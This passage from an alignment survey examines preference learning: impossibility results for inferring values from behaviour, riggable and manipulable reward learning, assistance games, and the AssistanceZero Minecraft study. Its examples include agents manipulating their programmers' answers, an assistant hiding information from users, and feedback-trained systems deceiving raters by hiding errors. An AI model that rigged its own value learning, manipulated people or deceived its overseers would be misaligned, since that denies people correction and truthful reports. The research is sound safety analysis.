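Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of program length.

A short program can produce the policy by applying any compatible planner to its reward function, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few lines of code can also turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. For example, the pair with no preferences consists of a planner that always follows the policy and a reward of zero. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest compatible pairs, to within a constant.

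Changing the sign of both the planner and the reward function also gives a pair that fits the same behaviour. If Alice pursues the reward function R with certain biases, her behaviour equally fits someone who wants the exact opposite and pursues it backwards. Describing this second person takes about as much code as describing Alice.

These proofs assume a reasonable programming language, in which the conversions are short. Anyone could design a language that encodes the true pair as a single 0 and makes everything else extremely long, but they would have to know the true pair first.

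To finish the argument, Armstrong and Mindermann need the true pair to be more complex than the degenerate ones. By the true pair they mean the one that matches human judgements about what is rational. They give three reasons to think it is complex:

- It has to state the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.
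- Judgements of rationality differ between cultures, between people in the same culture, and within one person when the questions come in a different order. Any particular pair has to settle all of these.
- People have looked for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

Armstrong gives a shorter version in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*. Biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does, so the extra information has to come from somewhere else.

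Some other measures of simplicity do no better. Penalising slow programs doesn't exclude the pair with no preferences, which runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three standard degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that other degenerate pairs would meet any required split of complexity.

### The unproved step

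NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, accepted *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) and published three reviews of it. One reviewer praised its "excellent quality, originality, and significance". Another found strong claims with few facts behind them, pointing out that the paper included no experiments with people and that existing methods perform well enough despite the known ambiguity. The third thought that the regret result added little to the work of Everitt and colleagues, and that the result about simplicity was the real contribution.

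The third reviewer also objected that the draft relied on a strong, unjustified assumption to prove that the true pair is complex. The authors' response persuaded the reviewer to raise the paper's score, but this step appears as a conjecture in a later version.

A critic later attacked the same step by comparing it with physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by laws L acting on initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. This equation also has degenerate solutions. The initial conditions could be empty and the only law could be that E happens, or the initial conditions could be E itself and the laws could leave it unchanged. The true laws are complicated too, and physicists have not finished finding them. The critic said that if the argument about preferences works, it should also show that simplicity can't identify the laws of physics, which few philosophers of science would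 accept.

More precisely, the critic objects that a degenerate pair is only as simple as the program it is built from. Suppose the shortest program for Alice's policy is a million bits long and works by applying her true planner to her true reward function. A degenerate pair built from that program might need 100 more bits, so a simplicity prior would favour the true pair by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. If instead some other program produces the policy with 1,000 fewer bits, the same prior favours the degenerate pair by a factor of 2⁹⁰⁰. Armstrong and Mindermann's three reasons show that the true pair is complex, but their argument requires it to be more complex than the shortest program for the policy.

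Armstrong replied that the true pair determines both Alice's policy and the size of her bias in every situation. A program for the pair therefore has to be longer than one for the policy alone, unless there is a short way to calculate the biases from the policy. The critic answered that this assumes the point in dispute, because if the true pair is the shortest way to produce the policy, producing the biases as well takes almost no extra code. Armstrong allowed that this was possible, but said that nobody has found such a short calculation, which he took as evidence against it.

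Others who joined the discussion questioned the comparison. Physicists see the same laws act on many different conditions and can create new conditions by experiment, but nobody sees Alice's planner act on a different reward function. Physicists can also do much of their work without choosing between theories that fit equally well. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong notes that either general relativity or a rival with exactly the same predictions would do for making predictions. But a robot that confuses coffee lovers with coffee haters brings the wrong drink, even though it predicts every order. Armstrong says in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that the purpose of working out someone's preferences is to satisfy them, which is different from predicting what the person will do.

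The critic replied that physicists need to separate laws from conditions when they ask what would have happened if someone had posted nuclear launch codes online. Under the degenerate law "E happens", posting them would have changed nothing.

The critic is right that nobody has proved the conjecture. But simplicity can succeed only if the shortest explanation of human behaviour consists of a planner and a reward function, which is doubtful. One participant would be "astonished" to find that people have a reward in their heads that drives what they do. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) even uses Occam's razor to argue that behaviour needs no underlying utility function, because people construct their preferences from memories, social context and identity. The critic also suspects that simplicity is not enough, because a better theory of the mind would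 probably have many components, and people would still have to debate which of them an AI system should serve and which it should improve on.

### Doing better than imitation

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion without a theorem. In what he calls the easy goal inference problem, a computer with unlimited computing power has a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considers the problem wide open even though this setup removes every practical difficulty.

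Accuracy, the usual standard for a good model, does not apply here. A perfectly accurate model of Alice would let a robot book exactly the hotels she would have booked, including the ones she would regret. To do better than Alice, the robot has to know which of her choices were mistakes. Its model of her errors is therefore central, because it determines which parts of her behaviour the robot reproduces. The robot can't find out whether that error model is good by collecting more data about what she does.

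A crude model of human error is good enough for narrow tasks. A program can learn to drive from one place to another by assuming that human drivers choose well apart from small random errors. Christiano doubts that this would work for designing a city or running a company. Ordinary progress in AI will probably make human behaviour easier to predict, but progress in cognitive science might only show that the question of what people want "wasn't well defined".

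### Small errors in the human model

Designers can avoid the theorem's conclusion by assuming a particular planner, but they may assume the wrong one. Steinhardt and Evans describe how designers can be wrong about what a person can do, what they know, or what they are planning. For example, if someone walks to a café that has already closed, a robot that assumes they knew the opening hours will conclude that they wanted a walk.

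The most detailed example is about procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. A rational person would do it at once or never, but many people discount the near future steeply. Suppose the work costs Alice 1 point, the finished paper brings her 2.5 points a day later, and she divides anything t days away by 1 + t. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, while working tomorrow seems worth −1/2 + 2.5/3, or about 0.33. So she waits, and she reasons the same way each day until the last, when she does the work because the only alternative is to get nothing.

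Steinhardt and Evans ran IRL on a case like this. After six days, a model that allowed only for random mistakes assigned a very high probability to Alice not caring about the task. A model that also allowed for steep discounting never assigned this a high probability.

The theory that best predicts a person's behaviour can be wrong about what they want. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. The theory that they enjoy boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A theory that identifies the goal but wrongly predicts rest on two of the working days scores 98%. A system that selects for accuracy will therefore choose the first theory and predict that the person would keep working even if someone offered them a shortcut to the goal.

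That mistake would show up once a shortcut appeared, but other mistakes would not. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, Bob is a long-term smoker who would continue smoking even if a treatment for addiction worked for everyone. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well in a wide range of hypothetical situations. Steinhardt and Evans still think an AI system should not offer him cigarettes at random moments, since he may smoke only because he is addicted. They conclude that standard IRL would not find a person's true values even with unlimited data about hypothetical situations.

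Some errors in the human model are harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows which ones standard IRL methods tolerate. If Alice is noisily rational, her choices depend on rewards divided by her noise level β. A robot that assumes β is 5 when it is really 10 will infer rewards half as large as the true ones but still rank every policy correctly. These methods do not tolerate any error about how much Alice discounts the future or how her actions affect the world, and prior knowledge about which rewards are plausible helps very little. But the analysis counts any difference in the ranking as a failure, so it doesn't distinguish slight errors from disastrous ones.

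### What the theorem demands of real proposals

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think learning preferences is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from watching behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Examples include "anchoring is a bias" and "people are at least roughly rational".

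Most real proposals already include some assumptions about how behaviour relates to preferences. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell calls human behaviour the "ultimate source of information" about preferences. The impossibility theorem would apply directly if behaviour were the robot's only source, but an assistance game also includes a model of how the human's preferences lead to behaviour. It is therefore unfair to use the theorem to reject assistance games altogether, because the impossibility disappears once the critic includes an assumption that advocates already make.

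Given the theorem, those advocates still have to state their normative assumptions and defend them with something other than the behaviour the robot will observe. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues state theirs in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. They assume that people plan a little, act, and then plan again, which lets their program infer someone's goal even from a plan that fails. This assumption accounts for mistakes caused by limited planning, but it would not explain why Bob smokes.

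Other proposals infer preferences from what people say. The theorem also applies to speech, because speaking is a kind of behaviour and a listener has to judge whether a statement, such as a politician's promise, is sincere. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, hopes that a few labelled examples of preferences, beliefs and biases might be enough to get started. A system that had learned to distinguish these three categories could then use psychology papers and novels as evidence about people, instead of treating them as more behaviour to predict.

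Armstrong also describes a pessimistic case, in which the categories overlap too much for a few examples to separate them. Anchoring is formally very close to a taste, and the moral preference for purity reuses part of the emotion of disgust. A couple of bits of information would exclude the three standard degenerate pairs, but many pairs nearly as bad would remain. A more intelligent system would do no better, because the examples would not settle the unclear cases.

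A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. If Bob smokes but approves when a friend hides his cigarettes, the difference may reveal a bias. This would require fewer assumptions, but the designers would still have to assume that Bob's approval is closer to his real preferences than his smoking is.

It might also help to look at how people decide. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is playing very confidently. She may want to win money, or to lose in order to flatter him, so the two possible reward functions are exact opposites. She calls his bet. Either she wants the money and has worked out from her cards that she will probably win, or she wants to lose and has concluded from Bob's confidence that she will. Someone who could read her decision procedure could tell which. But they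 would have to know which part of the procedure represents her chance of winning, and that is much harder to find in a brain than in a program with labelled variables.

Even a system that infers preferences correctly could be dangerous. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn that a system that learns people's preferences will inevitably learn about their irrationalities too, and could use this knowledge to exploit them.

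### What each party gives up

In the scheme for no-go results, the goal is to infer what someone wants from their behaviour. The framework divides a person into a planner and a reward function. The main assumptions are that the robot knows the whole policy and has nothing else to go on except a preference for simplicity. The responses differ in which of these they drop:

| Response | What it gives up | What it still has to show |
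|---|---|---|
| Add normative assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann propose | The assumption that the robot has only behaviour and simplicity | That the added assumptions are right |
| Inspect how people decide | The assumption that the robot sees only the policy | What the parts of a brain represent |
| Stay within narrow tasks | The goal of learning preferences in general | That a crude error model is good enough for the task |
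| Imitate people | The goal of doing better than they do | That human performance is good enough |
| Reject the split into planner and reward, as *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* does | The framework | What an AI system should serve instead |
| Defend simplicity, as the critic's argument from physics does | Nothing | That the true pair is the shortest way to produce the policy |

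*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also challenges the framework's assumptions that people approximately maximise expected utility and that a reward function can represent their preferences. It proposes alternatives that allow for limited thinking and for values that people cannot compare. These alternatives might describe people better, but they still require normative assumptions. For example, a system that treats Bob's smoking as the result of limited thinking still assumes that his smoking is a mistake.

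Adding normative assumptions requires the least change, since it keeps both the goal and the framework, and most researchers already do it. But the robot can't discover from behaviour that an assumption is wrong. If Alice in fact always orders the drink she dislikes, the robot that was 99% sure she loves coffee will bring her coffee every day, and her later orders will give it no reason to stop.

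## Agents that can influence what they learn

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns a robot that already knows everything Alice will do. A robot that learns while it works can affect the evidence it learns from, because it chooses what to ask, whom to ask and when. If its goal depends on the answers, it may have a reason to influence them.

### Cake or death

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) is named for a problem in which an agent's current values lead it to manipulate the process that decides its future values. In the main example, taken from an Eddie Izzard sketch, an agent thinks baking cakes and killing people are equally likely to be the right thing to do. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death scores 1 on the matching utility function. Before acting, it can ask its programmers which is right, and it will accept their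 answer completely.

The naive agent judges everything by its present, evenly divided values. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, worth 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If it asks, half the time it hears "cake" and bakes one cake, worth 0.5 by its present values. The other half of the time it causes three deaths, worth 1.5. Asking is worth 1 on average, so it doesn't ask. Its mistake is judging a later action by values it will no longer hold. An agent that scores each outcome by the values it will have by then expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 from asking, so it asks.

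This repair fails if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it predicts that the programmers will say "cake". Asking leads to one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly divided between cake and death, and three deaths are still worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask and kills three people.

A Bayesian agent could not treat facts this way, because anyone who knows what they will believe tomorrow should believe it today. Armstrong proposes the same rule for values and calls it "conservation of expected ethics". If C(u) is the claim that u is the correct utility function, then for every u and every action a,

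E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u))

An agent that follows this rule and expects to hear "cake" is already certain that cake is right, so it bakes the cake without asking.

The rule still allows an agent to avoid learning some facts about its values. Suppose the agent can make three of either cake or death, but only one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. With its values divided between the two, it expects a utility of 1.5. If it then learned that the harder option is the right one, it would expect only 1, so it avoids learning this. The rule permits this because cake and death remain equally likely to be right. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold given any fact, including which option is easier. But it is unclear how to design such an agent, and Armstrong says the condition may be too strong to be useful.

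As a fallback, the paper takes the utility indifference that Carey tested for shutdown and applies it to any change in the agent's values. An agent that expected 10 under its old utility function and expects 4 under the new one gets 6 to make up the difference. However, such an agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, and it may not maintain the machinery that updates its values.

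### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of the problem. It defines a learning process as any rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions given the agent's complete history of actions and observations. The definition is deliberately broad and even covers an agent that writes down its own reward function and then reads it.

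In the paper's running example, a child decides whether to become a banker or a doctor by asking one parent and adopting the career that parent names. The banker reward function is easier to satisfy, so it gives a reward of 10, while the doctor one gives 1.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the agent's history matters only as evidence about the world. Write μ for a possible environment and h for the history. The process is uninfluenceable if some fixed rule P(R | μ) links environments to reward functions, so that

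P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

A process is unriggable if the agent can't change the average reward function it expects to end up with, whatever policy it follows. Otherwise it is riggable. Whether the child's process has these properties depends on what the child believes about the parents:

| The child's belief | Effect of choosing the other parent | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but on either career with equal probability | None | Uninfluenceable |
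| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently | Changes the result half the time, but not the average | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Always changes the result | Riggable |

In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Carey suggests an analogy with medical trials. Uninfluenceable learning is like a treatment that has no effect on any patient, while unriggable learning is like one whose effects average out to zero.

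Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. The converse is almost true, since Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has a matching uninfluenceable process that leads to the same best behaviour. But the matching process may have strange reward functions. In the independent parents example, if both parents favour banking, it gives the child a reward function equal to one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward.

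Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the reward functions, so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. With or without the swap, there is a 50% chance that it will be rewarded for a white win and a 50% chance that it will be rewarded for a black win, so the process is unriggable. But if the agent can win 60% of its games when it tries to win and lose 99% when it tries to lose, it will choose the swap and then try to lose.

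### Choosing what is worse by every standard

Riggable learning has a stranger consequence. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 point under both reward functions.

| Choice | Score as a banker | Score as a doctor | Career the child adopts | Score the child expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
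| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

The child knows that asking the mother is worse by both standards, but asks her anyway because 9 points on the easy reward function are better than 1 on the hard one. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does it. An agent with a riggable process does not always do it, but some relabelling of the reward functions would always make it the agent's best policy.

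They also trained agents on a small grid. The father stands one square from the start, and the mother stands two squares away on the other side. Money is to the north, a stethoscope is to the south, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that asks nobody stays evenly divided between the two careers. For comparison, a second agent takes its goal from what the mother would say if it went straight to her, which the researchers treat as the correct answer.

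| Parents' answers | Standard agent's own estimate | Standard agent's true score | Comparison agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, either career | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say but walks over to ask her anyway, because only hearing the answer makes it a banker. In the second row, it knows that both parents would say doctor, so it asks neither and takes the money. In the third row, it asks the father because he is closer. The true scores depend on treating the mother as the authority, but the pointless question in the first row and the refusal to ask in the second would be faults whichever parent was the authority.

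The comparison agent illustrates a general fix. Designers could tell an agent to maximise the reward function that a person would have written and put in an envelope an hour from now if no one had ever switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the person would have written. Applying the same change to any learning process makes it uninfluenceable.

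However, it also makes correction harder. Armstrong and colleagues say a learning process that people can modify while the agent runs is almost certainly riggable. The agent with the envelope would treat a new instruction as evidence of what people would have written, and could ignore the instruction if it thought its own presence had changed their minds. So designers have to get much more right in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a parent. This conflicts with the main reason for wanting corrigibility, which is that designers will get some of it wrong.

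*Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, shows that a procedure can look careful and still be riggable. An AI system wants to know whether people prefer cake or death, and can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. If it questions a guard at random and believes the answer, this is genuine learning, though it may learn the wrong thing. If it first works out which guard is honest and commits to an answer only when it is sure, the process is riggable. When it suspects that the honest guard will say "cake" and death is easier to provide, it can stop investigating just before it is certain, or force that guard to say "death".

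A reader commenting on the post called the paper's mathematical route "most likely a dead end". The reader's example is a system that is certain from the start that its goal is to make its teacher smile. No action can change that goal, so the process is uninfluenceable, but the system has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. The example shows that an uninfluenceable process can be dangerous, but it doesn't refute the paper, which says only that these properties are desirable and treats the choice of what to learn as a separate problem. The reader would add constraints that separate the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment, so that designers can remove the system's incentive to change that state of mind.

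### One policy that learns and acts

Rohin Shah, first author of *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), defends a different setup. Shah told TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, that the paper aimed to explain why existing models of assistance were so attractive. Shah described the alternative as a system with two separate modules, one of which tries to figure out what people want. In an assistance game, by contrast, a single policy chooses every action, including the questions it asks, based on how that action will affect the human's reward.

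A small kitchen example shows the advantage of using a single policy for both learning and acting. Rob is cooking for Alice, who will be out for an hour and is equally likely to want curry or fish. The right dish is worth 10 points, the wrong one is worth 2, and serving dinner an hour late loses 3. If Rob settles on a goal before he starts cooking, he can either guess now, for an average of 6 points, or wait for Alice, for 7. With a single policy, he can cook rice, which goes with both dishes, ask Alice when she gets home, and then make the right one, for 10 points. Engineers could add a rule about preparing rice to a system with separate modules for learning and acting. In an assistance game, they don't need to, because the plan follows from maximising Alice's reward under uncertainty.

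An assistance game also rules out the behaviour in *Pitfalls*. Alice's reward parameter θ is fixed before play begins, so Rob can learn about it but can't change it. Suppose the child treats the parents' answers as evidence about which career is really right. Both careers start out equally likely, and the mother is right 80% of the time and the father 60%, independently. If the child knows that she will say banker and he will say doctor, the probability that banking is right is

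(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 73%

It is 73% whichever parent the child asks, so there is nothing to gain from choosing the one with the easier answer.

This protection depends on the human model. If the model treats whatever the programmer says as automatically what the programmer wants, the agent can again choose its goal by influencing what the programmer says, even though it has a prior and updates it. Defenders of assistance games accept this. They claim that the best policy in an assistance game never rigs its learning relative to the game's own prior. An agent with a bad prior or a bad human model may do harm, but they would not call that rigging.

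An agent can cause similar harm without changing θ or violating Bayes' rule. Suppose Alice would refuse an addictive drug if Rob asked her, but would want more once someone had forced it on her. Rob models Alice as always knowing and pursuing her own reward function. Her refusal and her later craving both fit a function that rewards keeping her off the drug if he asks first and giving it to her if he doesn't. If forcing the drug on her scores higher under that function, Rob does so, because he treats her addiction as a preference she had all along.

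### When a helpful assistant hides information

Even if Rob can't change Alice's preferences, he may be able to change what she sees. Emmons and colleagues study assistance games in which neither player sees everything, the same kind of imperfect information that Garber and colleagues used in the off-switch game. In these assistance games, Rob's action counts as observation interference if he could have taken another action that had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but gave Alice more information.

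An assistant with Alice's goals often has a reason to be open. In one example, Rob, the assistant, tries to install software with a 50% chance of success, and can turn on logging first. Alice can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only if the installation succeeded, and expects 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns on logging. More generally, an assistant that sees only what Alice can see never needs to interfere if she also plays as well as possible.

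The paper finds three reasons why an optimal assistant might interfere anyway.

An assistant might hide information from a person to communicate something only the assistant knows. Suppose Alice asks her assistant, Rob, for a list of available software versions, and Rob knows which ones are compatible with her system but can't tell her. If ten are available and three are compatible, she has a 30% chance of picking a compatible one at random from the full list. If Rob removes the other seven, any version she picks will work. An Alice who knows Rob's policy learns more from the shortened list than from the full one, even though the shortened list looks less informative on its own. Emmons and colleagues prove that every game of this kind has a best pair of strategies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't leave the person less informed. If Rob can talk to Alice, he has no need to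 hide anything.

Rob may also interfere with Alice's observations to find out what she wants. Alice is choosing between two computers built for ordinary processing, and Rob needs to know whether she would prefer one built for graphics. He makes one of them look like a graphics machine and watches what she picks. This is interference even at the level of the whole policy. The incentive disappears if she can tell him her preferences or uses her choices to signal them.

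The last reason is that people make mistakes. Alice has to choose between two settings for a command, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7 more than the other, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact difference. A short summary shows only which setting is better, so she always expects a difference of 4. Suppose she is noisily rational, with the noise level β from the off-switch game set at 1. She then gains 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because she often chooses the worse setting when she knows the difference is only 1. Perhaps surprisingly, Rob should give her the manual if she is more error-prone, with β above about 1.3.

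Emmons and colleagues simulated an assistant that hid some of five products from a shopper. Each product's value was the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The shopper saw one number for every product, and in one set of runs the assistant saw the other number for two of them. If the shopper chooses at random, hiding all but the product that looks best to the assistant raises the average value from 1 to about 1.21. A shopper who always picks the highest visible number averages about 1.33 with nothing hidden, so hiding four products would make that shopper worse off.

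By the definition of optimality, all of this interference serves the human, but it can become harmful if the assistant has the wrong goal, misjudges the human or chooses badly. In the software example, if Rob is wrong about which versions are compatible, Alice can't correct him by choosing one that he removed. If she knows his policy, hidden information only makes her less certain, but if she takes what she sees at face value, the fake graphics machine gives her a false belief about her options.

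If an assistant could easily have told someone what it knew or asked what they wanted, the first two reasons don't excuse hiding information. The third reason still might. Even an ordinary summary can count as interference under this definition.

### How the formalisms favour their conclusions

The papers reach different conclusions partly because they disagree about what determines the correct reward function.

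| Model | What determines the reward function | What the agent can influence |
|---|---|---|
| *Pitfalls* | The complete history, including the agent's actions | Which reward function it ends up with |
| Assistance game | A random draw before play begins | How much it learns about the reward function, and when |
| Assistance game with imperfect information | The same random draw | Also what the human learns about the world |

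In *Pitfalls*, an agent can choose its own goal unless the designers add a condition that rules this out, so manipulation is easy to find. In an assistance game, an agent can't change θ, so the definition rules out this kind of manipulation. Emmons and colleagues also keep θ fixed, and they score every strategy by the human's true reward. They can therefore find interference that helps people, but an optimal assistant's interference can never hurt them on average. None of the three models has a true reward function that changes as the agent works, so none can be used to study an assistant that gradually changes what people want.

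Assuming that a true reward function exists is not enough to prevent rigging. Armstrong translates the *Pitfalls* model into a separate formalism in which the user has a true reward function and the agent estimates it from data. This function is just part of the agent's environment. The agent's behaviour depends on the rule that turns the data into an estimate, and that rule can be riggable.

### Whether real methods have the faulty structure

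Some proposals have this structure. Armstrong (2015) says that the naive formula in the cake-or-death example comes from a common way of writing the agent's decision rule, and that Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper on learning values partly mixes the naive formula with the correct one. Procedures such as "ask your programmer" are also usually riggable, because the agent can influence the programmer's answer. A small change to the environment can be enough. Armstrong and colleagues mention an algorithm that is supposed to ask a user for a password but is rewarded when the user enters the correct one, so it has an incentive to tell the user the password.

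Training on human feedback, the main method in commercial use, is a less clear case. Developers first fit a reward model to people's ratings. The system can't change that model while training against it, so this stage is not riggable. The problem is closer to the one in the smile example, because the system learns to produce whatever gets good ratings. Emmons and colleagues point out that such a system has an incentive to deceive people when doing so improves their feedback, for instance by hiding error messages. By contrast, an optimal assistant would reveal the errors if Alice could use the information.

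If developers keep collecting ratings as the system improves, its outputs affect the next reward model. Armstrong and colleagues warn that human feedback becomes a target for optimisation when an agent learns its reward function while maximising it. But a system would learn to steer future ratings deliberately only if training rewarded its outputs for their later effects. Updates against a fixed reward model do not directly reward those effects. The *Pitfalls* results therefore apply more directly to an agent that plans ahead and keeps learning its goals during a long deployment.

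Researchers are also developing methods that treat the human's reward as something to discover. *AssistanceZero* presents assistance games as an alternative to training on feedback and says that they remove incentives for deception. That is fair for deception aimed at getting better ratings, but it doesn't cover an assistant that misleads someone for that person's own benefit. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games, in which the assistant sees the human's actions but not the state of the world the human is responding to. The paper measures success by how close the human and assistant come to the best joint strategy in hindsight. This standard takes the shared reward function as given, so it would not detect an assistant that made people easier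 to satisfy.

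## What trained systems show about the models

Researchers have trained an assistant on a fairly large assistance game and tested it with people. They have also measured how language models respond to flawed rewards and to orders to stop. These experiments can test the toy models, but a trained system may behave as a toy model predicts for some other reason. The best evidence for a mechanism comes from changing the proposed cause and seeing the behaviour change with it. A correct numerical prediction is weaker evidence, because a different toy model may give the same number, and a resemblance between outcomes is weaker still.

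### An assistance game in Minecraft

*AssistanceZero*, a 2025 paper co-written by Stuart Russell, describes an assistant that helps people build houses in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. The world is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and each position holds one of ten types of block, including air. The human sees a blueprint of the house, but the assistant sees only the grid and what the human does. Each correct block adds 1 to their shared reward, and each wrong one subtracts 1. The houses come from an earlier dataset, and the team held some out for testing.

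There are about 10^400 possible goals, too many for the assistant to list, so its neural network estimates the probability of each type of block at each position. The network also predicts the human's next moves, and the assistant uses both predictions to search ahead, much as AlphaZero does in chess.

The team first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best version of PPO built only about 7% of the house. The team's own method built 27% when working with a simulated human on new houses, and reduced the human's building actions from 200 to 158.

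The assistant needs a model of human behaviour to practise with. The team built eight and compared them with recordings of five people playing 18 games. Four of the eight appear below. The prediction error is the cross-entropy, which is high when a model gives little probability to what people did.

| Human model | Prediction error | House finished after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
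| Noisy reward maximiser | 12.23 | 79% | 100% |
| Reward maximiser that searches ahead | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with search | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 95% |

The noisy reward maximiser approximates the "noisily rational" human of the off-switch game. It was the worst at predicting real players, and it finished houses far too quickly. Assistants trained with either reward maximiser were also the worst at helping the other simulated humans. The convenient formula for Alice's errors therefore failed a direct test, at least for Minecraft players.

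The team used the model that combines imitation with search to compare assistance games with two other ways of training an assistant. One trained the assistant to predict what the human would do next, like an autocomplete tool. The other also trained it to imitate an expert human assistant. Each of these assistants built about 3% of the house or less and saved the human four or five actions. The assistance-game assistant built 26% and saved about 65 actions out of 245.

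Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three helpers: the imitation-trained assistant, the assistance-game assistant and a human expert. They rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 on a five-point scale of helpfulness, the assistance-game assistant 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistance-game assistant than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections, since after someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it broke others with the same fault.

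That response to corrections is good evidence for one mechanism in the toy models, in which a robot uses a person's actions to infer a hidden goal. The comparison between training methods is harder to interpret because the imitation-trained assistant had only about nine recorded games of expert help, while the other could practise at length with a simulated human. The team also left out full training on human feedback, because raters would have had to judge single moves, such as whether stepping left was better than stepping up.

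The study largely answers the objection that assistance games are too hard to solve outside tiny examples, and shows that a neural network can learn to play one. It leaves the main safety questions open. The test houses came from the same dataset as the training houses, so the assistant's prior was about right. People could see the blueprint, so they knew exactly what they were supposed to want. There was no off switch, and placing a wrong block lost one point and was easy to undo. Someone could test a bad prior in the same world by asking people to build something other than a house, such as a boat.

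In one variation, the team rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself, to help PPO learn. They warn that this may give the assistant an incentive to stop the human from building so that it can place the blocks instead.

### When an incomplete objective becomes costly

The Minecraft reward counts every block, but most written objectives leave out something that people care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove under what conditions such an omission is certain to do harm.

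In their model, the world has L attributes that a human cares about, and the human's utility U rises with each of them. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states s are possible. C also rises with each attribute, so the robot eventually has to reduce one attribute to increase another. The robot's objective, called the proxy, depends on only J of the attributes (J < L). The proxy rises with each of these J attributes, and the robot raises it as far as the constraint allows.

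The human's loss is then unlimited under two conditions:

1. For every utility level u, the set of possible states worth at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, if the robot changes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad.
2. At least one attribute that the proxy leaves out can fall far enough. For any u, however low, there is some floor for that attribute below which the human is sure to end up with less than u.

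Compactness is also necessary. Without it, some proxy and some way of optimising it would keep bringing the human back to an acceptable level.

Suppose Rob is renovating Alice's flat and can trade quiet, y, for comfort, x, subject to x + y ≤ 0. Alice's utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), so each extra point of comfort helps her less than the last, and each lost point of quiet hurts her more than the last. Rob's objective includes only comfort.

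| Comfort | Quiet | Alice's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | −1 | −3.1 |
| 3 | −3 | −20.1 |
| 5 | −5 | −148.4 |

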